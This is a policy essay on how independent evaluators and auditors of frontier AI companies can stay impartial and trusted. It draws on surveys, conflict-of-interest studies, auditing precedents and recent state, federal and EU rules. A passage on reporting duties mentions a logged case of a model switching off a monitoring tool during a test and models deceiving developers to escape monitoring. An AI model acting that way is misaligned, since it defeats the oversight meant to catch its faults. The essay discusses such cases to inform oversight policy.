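People can want independent tests without knowing whether to trust a particular evaluator, such as METR. Verasight came closest to asking about a particular judgement when it asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to answer. Since most respondents couldn't choose between the federal government and a well-known company, very few people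 are likely to have a considered view of an evaluator like Apollo Research.

Two other surveys found the same gap. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters in a Fox News poll favoured caution by about four to one but agreed little on who should regulate AI. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. On a scale of 1 to 10, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people picked "none of the above" than any other answer.

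Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as having no opinion. It could also mean that respondents distrusted everyone on the list or wanted an option that wasn't there, since the list had governments, firms and partnerships but no independent expert body. Operating an AI system is also a different job from checking one, so a person might trust a public-private partnership to run a model and still want somebody else to audit the partnership.

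None of these questions specified who would pay the evaluator, whether the company could edit the evaluator's report, or what would happen after a bad result. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* argues that without independent funding and guaranteed access, the public won't see evaluation as independent. That is plausible, because 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and might also distrust an evaluator those leaders had picked. But it is a prediction about how people would react to facts most of them don't yet know, and experiments test such predictions better than polls do.

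### What people do when they learn about a tie

One of the clearest measurements of how funding affects trust comes from medicine. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying each trial's rigor and funder, and 269 responded. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had, and about a third lower than when the summary didn't mention funding. The doctors marked down industry-funded trials about as much when they were rigorous as when they were weak.

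People would probably be similarly less trusting of company-funded AI evaluations, however careful the work was. An evaluator that disclosed its funding could therefore look worse than a rival that didn't, at least until people learned about the rival's funding, as happened with FrontierMath.

Ties through jobs and shares have a similar effect. Samena Chaudhry and colleagues (2002) sent 300 readers of the medical journal *BMJ* a short study. Those who read that its authors worked for a company and might hold shares in it found the study less important and less believable than those who read that the authors had no competing interest. For *Employment Effects on Auditor Independence* (1978), Eugene Imhoff asked accountants and people who use company accounts about auditors who leave to work for a client. Respondents had more doubts about the auditor's independence if the auditor had supervised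 the audit and moved soon afterwards.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always help people judge it. Nicholas Dopuch, Ronald King and Rachel Schwartz ran laboratory markets for *Independence in Appearance and in Fact* (2003), in which investors could learn that an auditor also earned other fees from its client. When those fees were a misleading sign of whether the auditor was independent, disclosing them made investors' beliefs less accurate. Similarly, if METR's ties to AI companies have not changed its main conclusions, readers who learn only about the ties could trust those conclusions too little.

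Separating staff can restore some confidence, at least among professionals. D. Jordan Lowe, Marshall Geiger and Kurt Pany (1999) asked bank loan officers about a company whose outside auditor also did its internal auditing. They had more confidence in the auditor's independence when different people did the two jobs. They had the least confidence when the auditor also took on management's work. By that logic, Accenture could reassure some readers by separating the staff who test Claude from those who sell it.

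The general public may be harder to reassure. John Besley and colleagues (2019) described research partnerships to members of the public, along with various steps to limit conflicts of interest, and found that such steps may have little influence on how fair people think the research process is. A loan officer knows what an auditor does and can see why separate staff would matter, but most people hearing about an AI evaluator for the first time lack that background and may remember only that the company was involved.

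### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the person with the conflict behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and the rest earned more when it was high. Half of the advisers in the second group had this conflict of interest disclosed to the people they advised.

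Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about it. Cain and his co-authors propose that advisers may exaggerate more to counter the discount they expect, or may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

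The coin game leaves out much of what keeps an evaluator honest, since its advisers had no reputation to lose and nobody would test the same jar again. It is still a reason not to treat an evaluator's disclosure of its funding as enough on its own.

In a later study, *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. The pressure matters more for an official who meets an evaluator in person than for someone reading a report at home.

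Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) is more encouraging about disclosure. When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, knowing they would have to disclose it led many to avoid it. Disclosure should therefore help most with ties that an evaluator can avoid, such as shares, and less with ties such as an old friendship with someone on the training team.

### Labels on AI systems

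Most people will never read an evaluator's report, but they might see a label showing that an AI system has passed an audit. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about such labels in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. The labels increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The interviewees thought a label could settle worries about privacy more easily than worries about how well a system worked.

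A label can raise trust whether or not the system deserves it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) examined websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged sites for certification, and found that they were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without the seal. The standard was low, and the sites with the most to gain from looking respectable had the most reason to apply. California's IVOs could have the same problem, because verification is voluntary and a company with a doubtful product may want a certificate more than a company with a good one.

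### How to test the effect of enforcement

The experiments above change what people know about an evaluator's ties, or whether a product has a label. To test whether having enforcement powers reduces public trust in an evaluator, an experiment would have to change only those powers.

A survey could do this by briefly describing an invented evaluator that has just tested a new AI model. Each respondent would read, at random, that the evaluator can only publish its findings, that it must also report serious ones to a regulator, or that it can block the model's release. Half would also read that it identifies customers who misuse the model and reports them to the police. The description would also vary who pays the evaluator (the company or a public fund) and what it found (a serious fault or none), making 24 versions.

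Respondents would then answer separate questions about whether the evaluator is impartial, whether they believe this report and whether the model is safe to use. The answers could differ, since someone who thinks an evaluator is biased against AI companies might find its clean report especially convincing. The finding also needs to vary, because the power to block a release might make a clean report more believable, since the evaluator could have blocked the release, but make a critical report look like an excuse to use that power.

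With 3,000 respondents, about 1,000 would read about each level of power. If roughly half of people believe the report to begin with, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points. Testing whether power affects clean and critical reports differently takes a much larger sample. With 3,000 people, the two effects would have to differ by about 13 points to be detected, and detecting a difference of 6 points would take about 12,000 people.

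The polls give some reason to expect that enforcement would raise public trust, since 80% of Verasight's respondents wanted the government to be able to block a risky system. Policing misuse could raise or lower it. More of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), so many might welcome an evaluator that catches fraudsters. They might be less keen after reading that it searches customers' conversations, so half of the misuse descriptions should include that detail.

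The survey should also check whether people trust the evaluator too much. Some respondents could read the figures for the timid evaluator in the earlier example, which reports only half of the problems it finds, and then estimate the chance that there is a problem despite a clean report. The right answer is about 20%. If people gave lower estimates for an evaluator with more power but the same record, the power would be making them overconfident.

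Members of the public can't say whether AI companies would be less candid with an evaluator that had to inform a regulator, so finding out would take a second, anonymous survey of AI company staff. It would ask whether they would mention an unrecorded test result to such an evaluator, or to one that could only publish. The sample would be small, staff would be guessing how they would behave, and after the dismissals at OpenAI some might not believe that the survey was anonymous. A better test would be for a company to introduce a reporting duty for one group of evaluators before another, and then compare how many problems staff volunteered to each group.

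Neither survey could reproduce the politics surrounding a real evaluator. An invented evaluator has no record for politicians to attack, and Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about fact-checkers before Facebook began acting on their ratings. Repeating the experiment with METR, CAISI and UK AISI by name would help show how much of the public's reaction comes from an evaluator's powers and how much from what people have already heard about it.

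## Should auditors be able to punish, or only report?

Lawmakers are deciding how much power auditors should have before anyone has tested how that power affects trust. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has created an official status for auditors, and in November it published proposals that would let state officials shut down a dangerous model. The main designs differ in who decides the consequences for a company after a bad finding.

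### Auditors that only supply evidence

Kalkar and colleagues propose treating an auditor's findings as "evidence, not verdicts". An independent verification organisation (IVO) tests an AI system and describes what it found, and a regulator, court, insurer or buyer decides what to do about it. Three more principles separate the other roles. Lawmakers and standards bodies write the rules but don't apply them. A licensing body checks the IVOs, so that they don't police themselves. Companies pay for evaluations through a shared fund but can't choose the evaluator or alter its findings.

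An IVO that never imposes penalties doesn't have to defend them, so it has less reason to exaggerate a fault to justify a fine, or to play one down because a delayed launch would cost a company billions. It can also report that it had too little evidence to judge. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to have this option so that a company can't pass by withholding records. If a company refuses to hand something over, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

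The company and the licensing body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if something needed correcting. The public would get a standard statement of what the IVO had tested, the result and its limits.

Reporting works only if somebody acts on the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in how the field develops, but they acknowledge that many of the bodies they describe don't exist yet. Officials may also ignore tests, as they apparently ignored CAISI's when they fought over Anthropic's models in June.

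An evaluator that can't fine anyone still has something close to a veto if its findings decide whether the government may act. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Under such a bill, companies would have as much reason to pressure the evaluator as to pressure the regulator.

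### Private regulators that can fine

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private bodies much more power. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules and check that the company followed them. A regulator whose clients missed the government's targets could lose its licence.

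In this scheme, a private regulator could also penalise its clients. Scholl points out that if a certifier can only refuse a certificate, it loses a paying customer each time it does so, whereas a private regulator could fine a customer without losing it. Hadfield and Clark mainly argue that governments struggle to hire technical experts and to revise rules as fast as AI changes, and that competing private firms could do both.

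The weakness of Hadfield and Clark's proposal is that a company chooses the private regulator that can fine it, and can switch to a gentler one. In American stockbroking, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body supervised by the SEC, fines and bans brokers. Nearly all firms that deal with the public must join it, so they can't switch to a gentler regulator. A single private regulator for AI would also prevent switching, but it would remove the competition between regulators that Hadfield and Clark count on.

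The threat to withdraw a regulator's licence is also weakest for the worst risks. A government can count fraud losses every year and see which regulator is failing, but a regulator that tolerates a small chance of a catastrophe will appear to be doing well until the catastrophe happens.

### Certificates that help in court

Under Fathom's model, a company volunteers for certification and gets some protection from lawsuits in return. The case for it starts with a Fathom author's argument, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to say about their systems. Legal protection gives companies a reason to let someone else check, even where no law requires it.

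Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill's legal protection for certified developers shrank as it moved forward, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In an early draft, a certificate was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft only presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The law that passed in September 2026 says that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. It also dropped the certifiers' duty to withdraw certification from systems that fell short. Connecticut's pilot programme, with up to five IVOs, still gives "evidentiary support" in civil cases to companies that pass, as Kalkar and colleagues note.

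Scholl objects that auditors would compete on leniency, as the credit rating agencies did. A company that wants a legal shield has an incentive to choose the least demanding auditor that can provide one. Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from shopping around, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve testing. This drawback seems smaller than Scholl suggests, because Kalkar and colleagues would let reviews of an IVO's past work influence its future assignments, so IVOs could still compete on quality.

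The more a certificate protects a company in court, the more a lenient auditor's approval is worth, and the more an injured person loses if the auditor was wrong. A certificate that offers little protection, like SB 813's, does less damage, but it also gives a company with something to hide little reason to seek an audit.

### Governments that test for themselves

A public agency that does its own testing has no client to please. The European Union has gone furthest towards this. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A California ballot measure that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January proposed an independent state commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

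An agency can judge safety without running every test itself. American drug companies run their own clinical trials and pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of the results. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes a similar arrangement under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

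Public testing replaces pressure from clients with pressure from politicians, and CAISI's halted reports show how strong that pressure can be. Kalkar and colleagues say government salary caps also make hiring harder. A public tester with the power to punish would also have to judge incidents that its own mistakes helped to cause, as UK AISI would have had to in July. Public work doesn't keep experts apart from the industry either. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

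### What the laws and bills require

None of the main laws and bills lets an auditor fine an AI company or block a model. They differ in whether they require audits and in how much of the auditor's report the government sees.

| Law or bill | Who must have an audit | Who receives the findings | Who can punish whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted | Nobody | No set recipient; IVOs send the state yearly reports on their methods | The state can suspend or end an IVO's status |
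| California AB 1405, enacted | Nobody, but auditors of compliance with state law must register from 2029 | The audited company | The state can remove an auditor from the register or refer it for prosecution |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, yearly from 2028 | The company, which sends redacted copies to the state and the public | The state attorney general can seek fines from the company |
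| FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Large frontier developers, with extra checks on the very largest | The company, which passes reports to federal and some state officials | Federal and participating state attorneys general can seek fines from the company |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it, for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | The company and the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can fine the company under the AI Act |

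The two California laws regulate auditors far more than they regulate AI companies. SB 813 lets a company pay market rates to the IVO that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 requires an auditor to tell the company about any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). The law doesn't require the company to show that report to anyone else.

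The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives an auditor access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. It must describe and justify the redactions. The company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety even if the attorney general asks to see it. The Act also exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected the state to obtain some.

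Only the Illinois attorney general can seek fines under the state's AI safety law, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company that built a dangerous model with less computing would escape the audit.

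According to PolicyRisk's summary, the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of whether each "large" developer followed its own published safety framework. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. "Very large" developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's safety measures were adequate.

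The bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is unclear about how much of the audit the government would see. One clause requires the company to send the Commerce Department's under secretary a redacted copy of the yearly audit. Another requires it to send the under secretary the unredacted version of anything it publishes with redactions. Since the company must also publish the audit, the second clause seems to cancel the first.

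The under secretary would also write rules on when a bad assessment requires corrective action, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. If those rules required the company to act on every serious IVO finding, the IVO would have much of a regulator's power without being called one. The bill went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

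Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search turned up no qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while the field is small, but it gives a company a reason not to search very hard. The company includes the evaluators' available reports in the safety report it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The evaluator provides evidence and the Commission decides on any penalty, which is close to what Kalkar and colleagues propose.

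### California's November plan

California's proposals would give regulators more of the evidence. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from Hadfield and three other experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release.

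Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the state would also consider assigning IVOs to companies itself. The month before, Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. State assignment would relieve much of that pressure, because the company could no longer decide whether to invite the auditor back.

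Only officials could order a shutdown, and they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat and lift it once the danger had passed.

This division makes the auditor's job easier, because an IVO that is 70% sure of a fault can report that level of confidence and leave an official to weigh it against the harm of stopping a product that millions of people use. The company gets a hearing in court before a judge who neither tested the model nor ordered the shutdown.

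In an emergency, though, officials would probably rely heavily on the IVO, because nobody else outside the company would know the model as well. The IVO's staff would know this when deciding what to tell officials. If a shutdown turned out to be a mistake, the public might well blame the IVO too, much as publishers blamed Facebook's fact-checkers for penalties Facebook had set.

The recommendations aren't binding, and legislators may adopt only some of them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", but he didn't mention audits in that pledge. If a state adopted the shutdown power without the auditors, it would have to rely mostly on the company's word when deciding when to use it. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's attention to independent evaluation, though it is much easier for a company to praise a proposal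 than to comply with it.

### Would a company see a reporting auditor as an enforcer?

An IVO that must give regulators unredacted findings has an enforcement role, even if it never fines anyone. A company that cares only about penalties will consider how likely and how large they are, not who imposes them. If a regulator fines the company for one in ten of the faults an auditor reports, the company expects to pay as much as it would if the auditor imposed the same fines itself. Separating the power to report from the power to punish therefore won't make such a company more candid unless it also changes the chance or size of a penalty.

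A $1 million fine in Illinois is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers. This makes an Illinois auditor a weak enforcer, and bad publicity from the published report will probably worry companies more than the fine. The FRONTIER Act allows $1 million a day for each violation, so one lasting a year could cost a company $365 million. A shutdown could cost far more.

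A duty to report also adds little where the company already has to tell the government. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California gives them 15 days, which the November plan would cut to 48 hours. If a fault counts as an incident, the company must report it to the government even if it hides it from the auditor.

The duty matters most for faults that fall short of the legal definition. One example is the earlier log of a model switching off a monitoring tool during a test. Under the Illinois law, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring causes a reportable incident only if the behaviour happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, the company needn't report the log. An engineer might still show it to an auditor who could keep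 it confidential, but perhaps not to one who had to pass everything to the state.

Legislators could protect some of this candour by letting auditors keep their interview notes and send regulators only their conclusions and supporting evidence. If a company promptly fixed a fault, they could also bar the state from fining it on the basis of a log its staff volunteered, much as the FAA can't use pilots' reports to NASA against them. The notes would need explicit protection, because after the Supreme Court's *Arthur Young* ruling, auditors can't count on judges to protect them from the government. The Illinois law keeps an auditor's notes from the public if the state obtains them, but it doesn't explicitly bar the state from obtaining them.

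If California adopts its plan, researchers could test all this by comparing how many problems staff mention unprompted to Illinois auditors and to California IVOs. The same companies would have both, but they can redact the auditors' reports before Illinois sees them, while the IVOs' findings would reach California in full. However, a company that feared California might say less to both.

### Compulsory audits and minimal compliance

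CalMatters reports that California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits. A common worry is that companies will do only what the auditor checks. Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluation will shrink to "streamlined checklists" once there is a lot of money in it. Scholl expects IVOs to offer the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as they can.

Illinois is especially open to this problem. The law firm Akerman explains that the state's audits largely test whether developers are following their own stated protocols. A company that promises to test every model for ten dangerous abilities can fail the audit by testing for nine, but it could hardly fail if it had promised only to test "where appropriate." The law requires every framework to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, but largely lets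 the company decide how demanding to be. A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. Kalkar and colleagues cite an estimate that leading companies release a new model about every two months, so one audit might have to cover six models.

However, companies can refuse voluntary audits or accept them only on their own terms. METR had to let companies leave its trial without public notice, and Meta declined to sign the EU's code. While considering SB 53 in 2025, California's legislature dropped a plan to make audits compulsory from 2030 because of opposition, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Voluntary checks may also attract less trustworthy companies, as TRUSTe's privacy seals did.

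The evidence favours making some audits compulsory. A company that does only the minimum in a compulsory audit still shows outsiders more than one that refuses a voluntary audit. Injuries fell at the California workplaces that Cal/OSHA chose at random for compulsory inspections, so compulsion can produce more than paperwork. But those inspectors had definite rules to enforce, which AI auditors mostly lack.

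The California Chamber of Commerce made this point against AB 1405, arguing that a register of auditors without clear standards "will breed distrust" (Citizen Portal). The Chamber represents businesses that the law might burden, but its warning is plausible, since one worthless audit by a registered firm could discredit the others. The final law directs auditors to follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, which leaves much to the auditor's judgment when evaluating frontier models.

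The FRONTIER Act's second check would assess whether a company's safety plan is good enough. This is a better defence against vague promises than checking whether the company followed its plan, but it requires more judgement, which leaves more room for the bias that Moore and his co-authors found in accountants. California's proposal for state standards would leave less room for that bias, if the state can write standards that stay current.

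Governments could also keep compulsory audits separate from deeper voluntary work. A compulsory auditor would check a few specific requirements and report to the state. An embedded evaluator such as METR would continue to look for problems the requirements don't anticipate, and would have to report only emergencies and serious crimes. Cal/OSHA already runs a free advice service separately from its inspections. A company might tell the embedded evaluator everything and the auditor as little as possible, but the auditor would lose only information it was unlikely to get anyway.

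### Who should receive evidence of a crime?

An auditor that reads transcripts or talks to staff may come across a crime it wasn't looking for, such as a customer using a model to plan an attack or an engineer selling access to an unreleased model. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act deal with part of this problem. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both require the developer, not the auditor, to tell the police or, in Illinois, another suitable authority within 24 hours.

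An auditor that finds evidence of a crime by a customer should normally give it to a named person at the company and leave the investigation to others. The company has the account records, can close the account and has legal duties of its own. American online services, for instance, must report child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse. The auditor's own report should still explain, without naming the customer, how the misuse got past the safeguards, because that is a finding about the company. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the auditor should call the police itself and then tell the company.

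Auditors need a way to report crimes by employees that bypasses managers who might be involved. An AI auditor could follow the same steps as American financial auditors, going first to managers, then to the board, and to the state attorney general only if the board fails to act. If the company has forged records to deceive the auditor, the auditor should go straight to the regulator, because the auditor can no longer rely on the company to pass anything along.

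Staff should know these rules before the first interview, as pilots do before they report to NASA. They also need to know that a remark about a botched test will not be shared outside the audit.

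## Which safeguards keep an evaluator impartial?

Rules about who receives a finding are little use if the evaluator has already softened it. The best evidence on how to prevent that comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how auditors got their work and pay, then checked whether their reports became more truthful.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already included familiar safeguards. An audit firm couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants still chose and paid their auditors, and a report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the readings.

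Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years, with the regulator's help. They made four changes at about half the plants, chosen at random. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, nearly twice the usual price and enough to cover proper measurements. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors, judged against the colleges' readings, earned 50% more than the least accurate.

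At plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges' re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of these plants' readings were false passes, in which the auditor reported a level within the limit when the true level was above it. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better incentives, rather than better auditors, caused the change.

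Pollution at the selected plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which fits with the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The average also depends on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% shrinks the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The auditors gave accurate evidence and left punishment to the regulator, which is the division of labour that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI.

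Nobody can say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every selected plant got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. An auditor whose readings are re-checked still has a reason to seem lenient if plants choose whom to hire, and an assigned auditor can't afford to measure anything if the fee is too small. The pollution that auditors reported at the selected plants jumped when accuracy pay began and did not jump elsewhere, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect, but the researchers didn't randomise that timing. There is therefore no good reason to expect the same result from an AI scheme that copies only the cheapest of the four changes.

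Re-checks would work fairly well for AI tests that have a definite score. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. Paying evaluators for accuracy is riskier when they must judge whether a strange answer was deception, because they might earn most by guessing what the re-checkers would conclude. The experiment is also weak evidence about developers' candour, because a college can measure a plant's smoke without the plant's help, while an evaluator can't read a log unless it knows the log exists.

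### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

Evaluators paid from a pooled fund have less need to please any one company to win their next contract. Koivula and Tlaie want frontier companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the companies together and provide the initial money. This could happen quickly, but the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so as a group they would still have much of the influence over evaluators that the fund is meant to reduce.

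Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay into a fund in advance. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it as it completed agreed stages of the work. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, because seeing them might threaten its impartiality. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

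Existing funds show how much it matters whether companies are compelled to contribute. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board relies on Meta to top up the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US government and the motor industry, keeps the committees that review its research separate from its sponsors. In 2000 it published a reanalysis confirming that people died younger in American cities with more fine-particle pollution. One result doesn't prove that the model works, but it shows that a body partly funded by carmakers can publish findings they had little reason to want.

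Random assignment is harder for AI evaluations than it was for audits in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do much the same job. A lottery might assign a test of a model's knowledge of viruses to specialists in mathematics. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose first identifying the evaluators qualified for the work, then rotating among them or having them compete for it. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, so there may often be only one qualified candidate.

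An evaluator still depends on an AI company that supplies everything its staff work with, even if someone else pays them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access behind them were at most partly independent. A provider can withdraw free computing, whereas a grant gives the evaluator control for as long as it lasts. A pooled fund should therefore pay for METR's computing as well as Apollo's fees.

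### Bans on shares and consulting

A ban on owning shares removes an evaluator's most obvious reason to want a good result, and the field loses little expertise. Bans on consulting are more disruptive. After Enron's collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

Evidence on whether consulting had biased audits was mixed. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies whose auditors earned a larger share of their fees from non-audit services were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, a common sign of manipulated accounts. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might go out of business. These results could both be right, because a missed bankruptcy warning is conspicuous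 and can lead to lawsuits, while a generous estimate is easy to defend. If so, a consulting ban would matter most for AI evaluators' ambiguous judgements, such as whether a safeguard is "adequate".

These bans don't cover money that reaches an evaluator indirectly. Someone can give shares to a sister, or work for a non-profit whose main donor has invested in the company being evaluated. A strict ban on donors with AI investments would remove much of the money that now lets evaluators refuse payment from companies. Disclosing the donors' holdings would put less of this funding at risk and at least let readers judge the conflict of interest for themselves.

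### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation means replacing evaluators before familiarity makes them lenient, as it seems to have done on repeat visits to clothing factories. But Gujarat's three-year limit evidently didn't keep its auditors honest, since each new auditor had the same reason to please the plant. Rotation also loses the knowledge that the outgoing evaluator has built up. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms periodically, and Mara Cameran, Jere Francis, Antonio Marra and Angela Pettinicchio (2015) found that the quality of audited accounts there was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

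An embedded evaluator has even more to learn about a company than a financial auditor does. Replacing a third of the team each year would bring in new perspectives without losing all of the team's knowledge of the company.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between evaluators and AI companies. Credit ratings again provide the best evidence. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before leaving, the analysts rated their future employers higher than other agencies did, but they didn't inflate their ratings of other companies.

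Job prospects can also make people tougher. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the agency generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. An evaluator hoping to join OpenAI is more like the credit analyst, because the future employer is the company being evaluated.

A cooling-off period must be long enough to make a job offer less tempting, but a long one will discourage people from becoming evaluators when AI companies pay so much more. Evaluation organizations could pay departing staff during the wait, if their funders would cover it. These organizations should also require staff to report job talks with an AI company as soon as the talks begin, and to stop working on any evaluation of that company at once.

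### Walls between evaluation and enforcement

An organisation that both evaluates models and handles enforcement or misuse cases can give the two jobs to different people, with separate files and managers. This separation is meant to reassure engineers that a remark about a failed test won't end up in an investigation of a colleague. It should also keep the enforcement team's view of a company from influencing the evaluators' judgement.

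The Gujarat researchers set up a limited information barrier of this kind. After the first year, they gave the regulator only summaries of how accurate the auditors had been, without the details it needed to punish particular plants. The re-checks could therefore test auditors without becoming a second set of plant inspections.

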